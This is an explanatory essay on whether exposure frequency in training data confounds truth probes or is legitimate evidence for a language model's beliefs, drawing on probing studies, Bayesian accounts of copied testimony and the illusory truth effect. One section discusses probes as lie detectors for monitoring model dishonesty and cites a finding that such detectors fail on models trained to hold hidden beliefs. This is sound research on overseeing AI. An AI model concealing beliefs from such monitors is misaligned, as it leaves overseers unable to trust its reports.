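# Is exposure frequency a confound or legitimate evidence for a language model's beliefs?

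## What is a truth probe, and why does exposure frequency trouble it?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to score how true a statement looks. Researchers train it on statements they already know to be true or false, then apply it to others. Some probe for credence, the model's degree of belief in a statement from 0 to 1, while others probe for ground truth, whether the statement is true. Scores tend to be higher for subjects and claims that appeared more often in the model's training data, and most researchers treat this as contamination. But people also believe familiar facts more firmly than facts they came across once, often with good reason, so it isn't obvious that a measure of belief should ignore exposure.

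### From text to score

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every possible token. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that govern its computations, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens. The procedure never checks the text against the world, so, as Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, it teaches a model to imitate text whether or not the text is correct. Roughly speaking, a sentence that occurs ten thousand times in the training text affects the parameters ten thousand times as often as a sentence that occurs once.

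The model first turns the text into a hidden state and then computes the next-token probabilities from that state, as *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) describes. The hidden state, or activation, is a long list of numbers, and the model produces a new one for each token at each layer. OPT-6.7b, one of the models that Azaria and Mitchell (2023) studied in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token.

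To probe a statement, a researcher runs it through the model and copies out the activation at one layer, usually at the last word or the full stop. A linear probe multiplies each number h by a weight w, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through the logistic function σ, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

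A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score depends on how far along that direction a statement's activations lie. Logistic regression finds the weights by adjusting them until true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0. A simpler method, which works about as well in large models, subtracts the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones and uses the difference as the weights. Neither method changes the model itself.

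The probe's output looks like a credence, but the probe is trained on labels. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) stress in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a probe most directly learns to predict the label. It can do this using any property of the training statements that correlates with the label.

### Where truth probes came from

Burns and colleagues built a probe without using labels. They gave models yes-no questions paired with each answer and searched for a direction along which the two answers' scores added up to 1, with a penalty to stop the search from settling on 0.5 for everything. On average, this method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly. More tellingly, starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on that model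 stayed at about 83%. The group wanted to recover what a model knows even when its output is false and no human can check it.

A few months later, Azaria and Mitchell used a supervised method. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a small non-linear network on the activations for five of the topics, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy reached 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. They intended the classifier to check sentences that a model has just written, so that the system can mark or delete any flagged sentence before a user relies on it.

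Levinstein and Herrmann then rebuilt the method and tested it on sentences with "not" added. Probes that classified about 81 to 83% of scientific facts correctly got only 37 to 41% of the negated versions right, which is worse than chance. The probes had evidently found something that accompanies truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggested that it might be "close association". Beijing is closely associated with China, even in the false sentence "Beijing is not in China."

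Marks and Tegmark addressed this by training probes on simple statements together with their opposites. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons then separated true from false Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. They also shifted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false translations along a direction found from sentences about cities, and the model then labeled these translations true with most of the confidence it gave to true ones. The transfer from numbers to Spanish has held up fairly well. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the published probes scored 0.97 on it, while a classifier that saw only the wording scored 0.49. In the same paper, however, a probe trained on "larger than" alone gets only 7% right on "smaller than" in the 13-billion-parameter model, so it was tracking something other than truth.

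Much of the current interest in truth probes is in using them to catch dishonesty. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, describes the usual "lie detector" as a truth probe that identifies when a model internally represents its own output as false. Auditors could use such a tool to examine a model before release, and operators could use it to monitor a deployed model or investigate an incident. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. The two activation probes among them did far worse on these models than on models that had only been prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

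### Three things called frequency

"Rabat is in Morocco" and "Tiztoutine is in Morocco" are both true. Rabat is the capital, and Tiztoutine is a small town that Azaria and Mitchell use to illustrate how a model ends up guessing. It is unclear what "seen" refers to when we say, as seems natural, that the model has seen the first statement far more often.

One candidate is entity popularity, meaning how often the training text mentions Rabat or Tiztoutine, whatever it says about them. Another is claim frequency, the number of times the text asserts that the place is in Morocco. In an invented example, Rabat comes up a million times, but only 20,000 of those passages state its country, because the rest, such as football results, take the location for granted. Tiztoutine comes up 50 times, mostly in gazetteers, and 40 of the entries give its country. Rabat then leads by 20,000 to one on entity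 popularity but by only 500 to one on claim frequency. Changing "Morocco" to "Tunisia" in both sentences leaves entity popularity unchanged but reduces claim frequency to almost nothing.

Familiarity is the trace that exposure leaves in the model. Researchers often estimate it by the probability that the model assigns to the text, which is very sensitive to wording. In Azaria and Mitchell's examples from OPT-6.7b, misspelling "Durant" as "Duarnt" in "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" lowers the sentence's probability by a factor of nearly 200 billion, though the claim is the same. "The Earth is flat" is almost 18,000 times as probable as "The world is round and rotates". Their probe scored the flat-Earth sentence at 0.03 and the misspelt one at 0.71, so it was at least not a simple readout of text probability. In the Moroccan pair, a model might assign a high probability to "Morocco" after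 "Tiztoutine is in" and still give the whole sentence a tiny probability, because the name is such an unusual string.

In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) asked the open model OLMo2-13B whether Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, and it answered correctly. It failed when the names were reversed. Both questions concern the same fact and the same two brothers, so neither claim frequency nor entity popularity differs between them. Only the order of the names differs, and text about the pair presumably tends to start with Diego. The pattern held across siblings, spouses, twin towns and neighbouring territories when one name had at least 100,000 mentions and the other fewer than 1,000. There was no significant asymmetry when both names were common.

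### Estimating exposure when the training text is closed

He and colleagues could count mentions because Ai2, the institute behind the OLMo models, publishes its training text, which most developers don't do. Even when the text is open, counting takes a lot of computation. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) needed seven days on 16 large compute nodes to index 7.4 trillion tokens for *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. So researchers generally use a substitute for counting.

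Wikipedia page views are the most common proxy for exposure frequency, on the reasonable assumption that people look up the things others write about. Mozafari and colleagues checked this for 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products, and found an average rank correlation of about 0.76 between page views and mentions in the training text (1 would mean identical rankings). *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the popularity of 525 concepts with their counts in The Pile, a widely used open training corpus, and found a correlation of 0.81.

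Those figures are somewhat inflated because Mozafari and colleagues kept only the 200 most and the 200 least mentioned entities of each type. Any measure that can separate famous entities from unknown ones will do well on such a sample. The correlation drops to 0.41 within the most mentioned group and to 0.10, which is close to useless, within the least mentioned group. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared page views with mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles and found a correlation of only about 0.34. Page views can roughly sort subjects into popular, middling and obscure, as in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), but they can't rank similarly obscure subjects, such as two Moroccan villages.

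Anyone who can read a model's probabilities can compute text probability without outside data. Training raises the probability of the text that the model trains on, so a high probability is some sign of past exposure. Text probability is also sensitive to length, spelling and rare words, as the basketball example shows. Page views approximate entity popularity and text probability approximates familiarity, but neither measures how often the training text asserts the claim, which is the quantity that matters most if exposure is to count as evidence.

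### One score, two explanations

Suppose a probe gives "Rabat is in Morocco" 0.88 and "Tiztoutine is in Morocco" 0.73. Both are true. Why the gap?

Familiarity may have inflated the first score. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* builds on a finding by Kang and colleagues that frequent names tend to produce activations with larger numbers overall. The probe computes its score from a weighted sum of those numbers. If the constant b is zero, doubling every number in the activation doubles the sum. An increase from 1 to 2, for example, raises the score from 0.73 to 0.88, even though the model's assessment of the claim hasn't changed.

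The usual training sets would not expose this fault because they contain so few obscure truths. Marks and Tegmark used only cities of more than 500,000 people and chose statements that their models very likely understood. Azaria and Mitchell had ChatGPT supply scientific facts "well known to humans". On such data, a probe can learn "true and commonly believed", one of the properties that Levinstein and Herrmann warn about, with little loss of accuracy. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data cannot separate truth from common belief. They could rule out text probability alone as the explanation, because truth and text probability are negatively correlated (−0.63) for negated statements about cities, but this addresses only one kind of frequency.

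The probe may instead be working as it should, and the model may really be surer about Rabat. Its training text placed Rabat in Morocco thousands of times and Tiztoutine a few dozen times. A sensible reader of the same text would also be surer about Rabat, at least if the passages were not all copied from one another. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) interprets the output of such probes as a degree of belief, which should differ between well-supported and thinly supported claims. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) goes further and characterises the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. If that is right, the model's beliefs are formed from exposure, and a probe unaffected by exposure would fail to measure them.

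On the first account, exposure is a confound because it affects the score without going through belief. On the second, exposure produces belief, which in turn produces the score, so belief is a mediator. A correlation between exposure and score fits both accounts equally well.

Testing a probe on false statements may not show whether a model has firmer beliefs about famous places or just larger activations for them. A probe that merely rewards famous names should raise its score for "Rabat is in Tunisia". But suppose it gives that sentence 0.12 and "Tiztoutine is in Tunisia" 0.27. We would expect these scores from a model with firmer beliefs about Rabat, but the doubled activation also produces them, because doubling a sum of −1 lowers the score from 0.27 to 0.12. The size of the activation might also be how the model represents its confidence, in which case the two accounts would describe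 one mechanism.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of probes that fail undetected in this way, concludes that finding out what a probe measures requires test cases where the possible explanations predict different results. Here, those would be claims the model has seen very often but does not believe, or claims it believes firmly after very little exposure. Ordinary lists of true and false facts contain few of either.

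## When does repetition give a good reason to believe a claim?

In the invented example of the two Moroccan places, the training text contains 20,000 statements that Rabat is in Morocco and 40 that Tiztoutine is. Whether that gap justifies a firmer belief about Rabat depends on where the statements came from. The 20,000 statements are strong evidence if each writer looked at a map, but if one writer looked at a map and the other 19,999 copied the result, together they are only about as strong as the one original statement. This difference can be calculated with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

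### What one more assertion is worth

Take a claim that starts with a probability of 10%, say that a certain village has a Roman bridge. Suppose that each source asserts the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. The likelihood ratio of an assertion is then 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. Bayes' theorem is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

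new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. One assertion doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11 or 18%. A second raises them to 4 to 9 (31%), and ten raise them to 1,024 to 9 (about 99%). Each source is weak, since it would assert the claim 30% of the time even if there were no bridge, but ten of them make an unlikely claim nearly certain.

The multiplication works only if the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that once we fix whether the claim is true, learning that one source asserts it does not change the probability that another does. We can't expect reliable witnesses to be independent in the everyday sense, because they tend to agree simply by describing the same thing. Barnett (2019) points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who each answer correctly five times in six will agree at least two-thirds of the time.

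Now suppose that the nine later sources copy whatever the first one wrote. Once the first has asserted the claim, the others are certain to assert it too, whether or not there is a bridge. Each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 1 = 1, so the odds stay at 2 to 9 and the probability at 18%.

Most real collections of sources fall between these cases. Suppose each later source copies the first with probability 0.9 and otherwise judges independently. If the first source asserted the claim, a later one asserts it with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 if the claim is true and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93 if it is false. Each later source that asserts the claim therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.032. Nine of them multiply the odds by 1.33, from 2:9 to about 2.66:9, which is a probability of 23%. Matching one independent source would take about 22 of these sources, and matching the nine independent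 sources that raised the probability to 99% would take nearly 200.

Readers seldom know how much copying went on, and even a slight suspicion of it can greatly weaken the evidence from repetition. Suppose ten sources all assert a claim, and a reader initially gives a 99% chance that they are independent and a 1% chance that they all reproduce a single text. If the claim were true, ten independent sources would all assert it only 0.6% of the time (0.6 multiplied by itself ten times), whereas ten copies would do so 60% of the time. Their agreement therefore raises the probability of copying from 1% to about 85%, and the probability of the claim ends up at 31%, rather than the 99% it would reach if the sources were certainly independent. Suspicion of copying matters much less for claims that any competent source would assert if they were true, because independent sources would then usually agree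 too.

### Denials and silences

Now suppose that each source can also deny the claim, with probability 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. In both cases, the remaining 0.1 is the probability that the source doesn't mention it. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of one half and cancels one assertion. A claim with 1,000 independent assertions and 1,000 independent denials therefore stays at its starting probability of 10%. A claim with four assertions and no denials has odds of 16 to 9, or a probability of 64%. Ranking the two by total mentions would put the 10% claim far ahead.

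This matters for popular myths, because people who debunk a myth have to mention it. In *Judging Truth*, a review of how people decide what is true, Brashier and Marsh give the example of the camel's hump. Many people believe it stores water, but it stores fat. Every article that corrects this mistake puts "camel", "hump" and "water" close together again.

A source's omission of a claim can also be evidence. In the earlier example, sources either assert the claim or omit it. A source omits it with probability 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false, so an omission has a likelihood ratio of 0.57. If a reader consults twenty such sources and only ten assert the claim, its probability is about 30%, even though the same number of assertions gave 99% earlier. But an omission is evidence against the claim only if the source would have been more likely to mention the claim if it were true.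 A football report from Rabat leaves out the country because its readers already know it, so that omission has a ratio of 1 and can be ignored.

An assertion can also have a likelihood ratio of 1. A manufacturer would presumably call its crisps healthy whether or not they were, so the combined ratio would still be 1 after ten thousand repetitions, and they would give no reason to believe the claim.

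### Do numbers count when sources depend on each other?

In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein compares checking a memory against itself to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. The second copy is bound to match the first, so it provides no further evidence about the events in the news.

With people it is harder to tell who is a second copy. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a layperson who has to choose between disagreeing experts and wonders whether to side with the larger group. He imagines a guru whose followers adopt every one of the guru's opinions. They are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they believe the same things, so their track records would look just as good. Yet their agreement adds nothing. To show why, Goldman splits the likelihood ratio for two people, X and Y, who both believe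 a hypothesis H:

P(X and Y believe H | H is true) / P(X and Y believe H | H is false)

= [P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H is true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H is false)]

The first bracket measures how strongly X's opinion alone supports H. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman notes that Y also adds nothing by agreeing with X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether H is true or false. He calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

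When one person, Y, agrees with another, X, the agreement is evidence for their belief only if Y is more likely to share it when it is true than when it is false. Y can meet this condition by forming the belief independently of X, as a second eyewitness or a separate experimenter does, or by testing X's reasons against objections that X never considered. Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable or less dependent on each other. For example, he argues that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them, at least if creationists rely more heavily on their opinion leaders.

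In a footnote, Goldman discusses the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that we treat experts as independent until we have a reason not to. Goldman rejects this default because people in one field so often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third party. The default matters a lot when we don't know where assertions came from. With ten assertions of the Roman bridge, Pollock's assumption gives a probability of 99% and the opposite assumption gives 18%.

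In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) accepts that counting how many people agree is often a bad way to judge a claim, but he argues that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not generally true. As Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, he objects that people may choose well whom to follow. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may know nothing about the weather but still be good judges of meteorologists. If several sensible people who know the meteorologist's record rely on the forecast, that is some reason to trust it more.

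The bridge example shows how much this can add. Suppose half of all sources are careful and half are careless. Both kinds assert a true claim with probability 0.6, but careful sources assert a false one with probability 0.1 and careless sources with probability 0.5. The average for false claims is 0.3, as before, so one assertion from an unknown source still gives the claim a probability of 18%. Now a second person, who has no idea whether there is a bridge but knows something about the source, repeats the claim with probability 0.8 if the source is careful and 0.2 if it is careless. This repetition raises the claim's probability to 27%. If nine people separately judge the source in this way and all repeat the claim, the probability rises to 40%. More copying cannot raise it further, because these people can at most establish that the source is careful, and a careful source's assertion has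 a likelihood ratio of 6.

So Coady is right that copying can be evidence, but this follows from Goldman's own formula. From the layperson's point of view, the second person repeats the claim with probability 0.5 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false, because true claims come more often from careful sources. These probabilities meet Goldman's condition for adding weight. How often copyists are this discerning remains in dispute.

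Coady extends the argument to rumours in a later book, *What to Believe Now*, which Alexandra (2014) reviews. Coady thinks a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads, because people are less likely to pass on one they find implausible. Alexandra accepts the argument about experts but not this one. A rumour can seem plausible to a group because it fits the group's other false beliefs, as the blood libel did among anti-Semites in medieval Europe. But Alexandra also cites research on workplaces where rumours tend to be accurate and to become more accurate as they circulate. In an office, people have a stake in getting the facts right, some have relevant information, and everyone knows who is unreliable, but little of this holds for an anonymous web page.

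Jennifer Lackey gave a different argument against the principle in 2013. According to Barnett, she distinguishes people who rely on a source critically from people who merely parrot it. If Chad copies Beth's answer on a logic exam after checking her work, or at least her competence, his agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. If he would copy anything at all, his agreement is no evidence, because he is not reasoning properly. Either way, Lackey argues, we don't need a special principle about dependence among people who are equally well informed and equally rational.

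Suppose Chad checks Beth's answer to a question with two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and Beth is right five times in six. Her answer alone has an 83% probability of being correct, or odds of 5 to 1. In Barnett's example, Chad finds and corrects half of any mistakes. If he never spoils a correct answer, his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.5 = 2 and raises the probability to 91%. If Chad had instead worked independently with the same accuracy as Beth, their matching answers would have raised it to 96%.

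Barnett replies to Lackey with an example in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Dawn determines the sex of chickens by how they move their heads. Millions of other people, who may never have met each other, do it by how the birds strut. Both methods are 90% accurate, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn judges a chicken to be female and the millions all judge it to be male, a bystander should think the two sexes equally likely. Everyone who uses the strut method was bound to give the same verdict, so together they count as one source. On Barnett's view, the weight of their agreement depends on whether we could have predicted it.

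Barnett recognises that a second answer can be worthless as evidence even when it isn't fully predictable from the first. Suppose Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless it shows a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can predict his answer for certain from hers, but anyone who has seen hers learns only the result of a die roll from his. Goldman's second bracket also covers this case, since Chad agrees with Beth with probability 5/6 whether she is right or wrong.

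Sources that don't copy each other can still fail to be independent. A thousand websites might each look up a town's coordinates in the same faulty database and all make the same mistake, and removing duplicated text would not reveal this. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) distinguish three ways in which reports can become linked: the sources may use the same evidence, have the same training, or talk to each other. All three can produce the same pattern of agreement, but they affect the value of the reports differently. People seem fairly good at allowing for shared training but tend to overlook the redundancy that comes from shared evidence.

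Independence isn't always an advantage. Pilditch and colleagues describe a result by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann about a measuring instrument of unknown quality. Repeating a test with the same instrument can support a hypothesis more than using a second instrument would, because consistent readings suggest that the first one isn't just producing noise. In *Mixing Expert Opinion*, Weatherson (2021) works through three cases of deferring to two experts and likewise gets answers that vary with prior beliefs about how the experts are related.

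A Bayesian network can represent these relationships for a handful of sources. It is a diagram of which variables influence which, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Pilditch and colleagues argue that in their current form such networks cannot represent even a small social network in which the people we listen to also listen to each other. Much of the text on the web comes from such exchanges, so no one can work out exactly how much weight 20,000 passages deserve, and readers have to rely on rougher signs.

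### Familiarity as a substitute for counting

One rough sign that a statement is true is how easily people process it. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Repetition increases it, but so do clear print, rhyme and simple structure, and people have trouble telling these causes apart. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, defend fluency as a guide to truth. They borrow their standard from Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. They require only that the process be right more than half the time.

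They consider only statements that a person has already met, and apply Bayes' theorem:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

They then assume that exposure makes true and false statements equally fluent. P(fluent | true) and P(fluent | false) are then equal and cancel out, leaving P(true | fluent) = P(true). If most of the statements a person has met are true, most of the fluent ones are too, and believing fluent statements is a reliable rule.

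But under this assumption fluency provides no evidence about which of those statements are true. Suppose that a person has encountered 100 statements, of which 90 are true, and that 70% of the true statements and 70% of the false ones have become fluent. That makes 63 fluent truths and 7 fluent falsehoods, so 90% of the fluent statements are true, the same percentage as among all 100. Believing only the fluent statements would be no more accurate than believing all of them. Reber and Unkelbach note that false statements may be less fluent because they fit less well with what a person already knows. If 80% of the truths and 40% of the falsehoods became fluent, about 95% of the fluent statements would be true, and fluency would then be some evidence of truth.

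Reber and Unkelbach estimate how strongly people rely on fluency from an experiment in which participants judged 58.7% of repeated statements true. They round this to 60% and again assume that 90% of the statements are true, which gives an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%. This is better than a coin toss, but someone who believed every fluent statement would be right 90% of the time.

The argument also doesn't cover the comparison between Rabat and Tiztoutine, because Reber and Unkelbach assume that all repeated statements are equally fluent, however many times a person has encountered them. Their argument supports trusting familiar statements, but it cannot justify more trust in a statement encountered 20,000 times than in one encountered 40 times. Justifying that would require truths to be repeated more often than falsehoods.

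A reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's paper applied the formula to all possible statements, including those the person has never encountered, and they report the result in a footnote. The reviewer supposed that one possible statement in a thousand is true, that a third of true statements are fluent, and that one false statement in a thousand is fluent. The formula then gives a probability of about 1/4 that a fluent statement is true. Reber and Unkelbach use this to show how much the answer depends on which statements we include. The example also reverses their own result. Fluency is still strong evidence, because it raises the probability of truth 250-fold, from 0.1% to 25%, but someone who believed every fluent statement would be wrong three times out of four.

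Reber and Unkelbach admit that there is no direct evidence on how many of the statements people encounter are true, or on whether truths become more fluent. But they give reasons to expect that truths do, mainly that a question usually has one correct answer and many wrong ones. The Great Pyramid has only one height, so people who get it right give the same figure, while those who get it wrong give different ones. The correct figure can therefore be the most common one even when most people are wrong. If 20% of published heights were correct and the other 80% were spread evenly over 40 wrong figures, the correct height would appear ten times as often as any wrong one.

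Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that the advantage disappears once a particular mistake becomes common. For instance, many people have heard that Einstein failed mathematics at school, which Brashier and Marsh list as a common misconception. The advantage is also weaker for yes-no questions, where everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

Reber and Unkelbach also appeal to honesty and coherence. Speakers generally say what they believe to be true, and one study of cancer information found errors in fewer than 2% of the statements it checked on both Wikipedia and a professionally reviewed database. True statements also fit together, and people seem to process coherent material more easily even when they don't notice the coherence. But encyclopedias are a favourable sample. Brashier and Marsh cite a study of Twitter in which falsehoods were 70% more likely than truths to be retweeted. Advertisers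 and political campaigners repeat claims because repetition persuades, and authoritarian governments keep true statements from becoming familiar. Reber and Unkelbach therefore warn that a good reason to believe familiar statements is not a reason to disbelieve new ones. By the same reasoning, someone who has never heard of Tiztoutine should be unsure which country it is in, not confident that it is outside Morocco.

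How often people mention something can be good evidence about it, apart from how often they repeat any particular claim. Reber and Unkelbach describe a study by Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer in which German students did better than American students at saying whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego, so they picked it. Picking the familiar city works because newspapers write more about larger cities. Familiarity misleads when something other than size drives the coverage. In another study they discuss, stomach cancer killed about five times as many people as homicide, but participants misjudged the two because the media report murders much more. Entity popularity may therefore be a fair guide to a city's size, but it is little evidence of which country the city is in.

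### How people respond to repetition

People believe statements more when they are repeated, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977 by asking participants to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). They repeated some statements in later sessions, two and four weeks after the first according to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later paper on the same effect. Participants rated repeated statements as more likely to be true than new ones, whether or not the statements were true.

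Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combine 182 studies from 1977 to 2025, with 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimate that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical repeated statement scores higher than about 64% of new ones. Ye and colleagues call this a small effect. An earlier meta-analysis of just over 50 studies, which Brashier and Marsh report, put it at 0.39 to 0.49.

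The size of the effect also varies a good deal between studies. Ye and colleagues trace some of the variation to the type of statement, the instructions participants receive at first exposure, how long they see the statement, and whether anything indicates if it is true. Brashier and Marsh mention unpublished work in which the effect doubled when experimenters left out the usual warning that some statements would be false. The direction of that change, at least, is rational, because an assertion is weaker evidence when its source admits to mixing in falsehoods.

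Other results are much harder to reconcile with a rational response to testimony. In 1992, Ian Begg and colleagues played half of their statements in a man's voice and half in a woman's, and told participants that one voice always said true things and the other always said false things. Participants later judged statements from the false voice to be true more often than statements they had never heard, although the warning should have made them less likely to believe those statements. Reber and Unkelbach suggest that the participants forgot which voice had made a statement but still found it easy to process. Forgetting the voice doesn't justify the increase, because half of the statements were supposed to be false. A participant who remembered only the statement had no more reason to believe it than to disbelieve it.

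Exposure can cause a belief without justifying it. These participants were mistaken to become more confident, but their confidence did rise, and an accurate measurement of what they believed would have to include that increase.

Exposure can even raise belief in a claim that nobody has asserted. Brashier and Marsh describe an earlier experiment by Begg and colleagues in which participants who had merely seen the phrase "hen's body temperature" were later more inclined to believe a specific figure for it. In another experiment, people read that crocodiles sleep with their eyes open. A week later, they found the opposite claim, that crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed, more believable than a new statement.

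Fluency also affects judgments of truth when there is no repetition. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in strong or moderate contrast against the background, and participants were more likely to judge the easily legible ones true. Print contrast is a very clear confound because it is unrelated to whether a statement is true.

But some of the effect seems to come from reasoning about repetition. Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach (2021), in *Truth by Repetition … without repetition*, told some participants that certain statements had appeared in an earlier session with other people. The participants hadn't seen any of the statements before, so none should have felt more familiar than the rest. They still rated the supposedly repeated ones as more likely to be true, although the effect was smaller than with real repetition. However, the instructions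 asked them to imagine how they would have responded if they had been through the earlier session, so they may partly have been acting out what they thought the experimenters expected.

The best evidence that people learn to read fluency as a sign of truth comes from an experiment Christian Unkelbach published in 2007. In a training phase, participants judged statements they already knew to be true or false, such as "A day has 24 hours". One group saw all the true statements in easily legible colours and all the false ones in colours that were hard to read. For another group, the colours were reversed. Both groups then judged obscure statements. The first group tended to believe the legible ones, as people usually do, while the second tended to believe the ones that were hard to read. The reversal carried over from colour to repetition. Participants who had learned to associate easy reading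 with falsehood also treated the ease of reading a repeated statement as a sign that it was false.

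## Should a probe report what the model believes or what is true?

Suppose the myth that Einstein failed mathematics at school appears so often in a language model's training data that the model believes it to degree 0.7. A truth probe that gives the sentence a score of 0.7 then measures the model's belief exactly, even though the sentence is false. The repetition makes the score misleading for a researcher who wants to know whether Einstein failed mathematics, but not for one who wants to know what the model believes.

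### Four things a probe could measure

Besides the truth and the model's credence, a probe could be designed to measure the credence that the training text justifies, or what people commonly say. All four can differ in the Einstein example. The story is false, so a perfect measure of truth would give it 0, while the model's credence is 0.7. If careful biographies deny the story and most of the passages that assert it are copied from one another, the training text might justify a credence of 0.1. If nine in ten of the passages that take a side assert the story, a measure of what people say would give 0.9.

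The right target depends on what the probe is for. Azaria and Mitchell's check on newly written sentences should report whether they are true, whatever the model believes. A lie detector should report the model's credence, because if the model believes the Einstein story, repeating it is a mistake rather than a lie. A developer who wants to know whether a model weighs its sources sensibly would compare its credence with the justified credence. Someone studying public opinion might only want to know what people say.

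| Target | Frequency is a confound when | Frequency is a useful cue when | Frequency is part of the target when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | people often repeat a falsehood, or seldom mention a truth | people repeat the true answer more than any false one | the claim is itself about frequency, such as "Smith is a common surname" |
| The model's credence | exposure changes the activation without changing the belief | exposure is known to have shaped beliefs of this kind | never in itself, but any change that exposure made to the belief is |
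| The credence the text would justify | passages copy each other, or mention the subject without asserting the claim | nobody can count independent sources, but their number rises with the total | it counts independent attestations |
| What people commonly say | a few writers produce most of the copies, or the count includes denials | only a rough proxy such as text probability is available | it counts how many people assert the claim |

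A probe learns to predict its labels, so declaring a target doesn't ensure that the probe learns it. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* points out that mistaken labels can favour properties such as being commonly believed or appearing in many textbooks. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the sentence that humans have five senses, which textbooks often assert but which isn't clearly true. If such a sentence is labelled "true", a probe that tracks common opinion will match the label better than one that tracks truth.

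Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, separated truth from one kind of common opinion. For each of 15 historical characters, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 on matching topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have believed that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. They trained one probe to separate true statements from false ones, and another to separate the two kinds of falsehood. In Llama 3.3 70B, the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular (cosine −0.003), so the truth probe was not tracking what people of Darwin's time would have said. It could still have been tracking what people say now, since modern writers reject both kinds of falsehood. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of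 belief.

### What removing frequency takes away

Exposure can make a model believe a claim more firmly, which changes the activation and raises the probe's score. Belief then mediates the effect of exposure on the score. Exposure can also be a confound if it enlarges the activations for familiar names regardless of what the model believes.

Suppose that, for the two Moroccan places, each tenfold increase in claim frequency adds 0.6 to the probe's sum by strengthening the model's belief and another 0.3 by enlarging the activations. The claim that Rabat is in Morocco appears 500 times as often in the training text as the same claim about Tiztoutine, which is 2.7 tenfold increases. If the sum for Tiztoutine is 1, the sum for Rabat is 1 + 2.7 × 0.9 = 3.43. The logistic function converts these sums to scores of 0.73 for Tiztoutine and 0.97 for Rabat.

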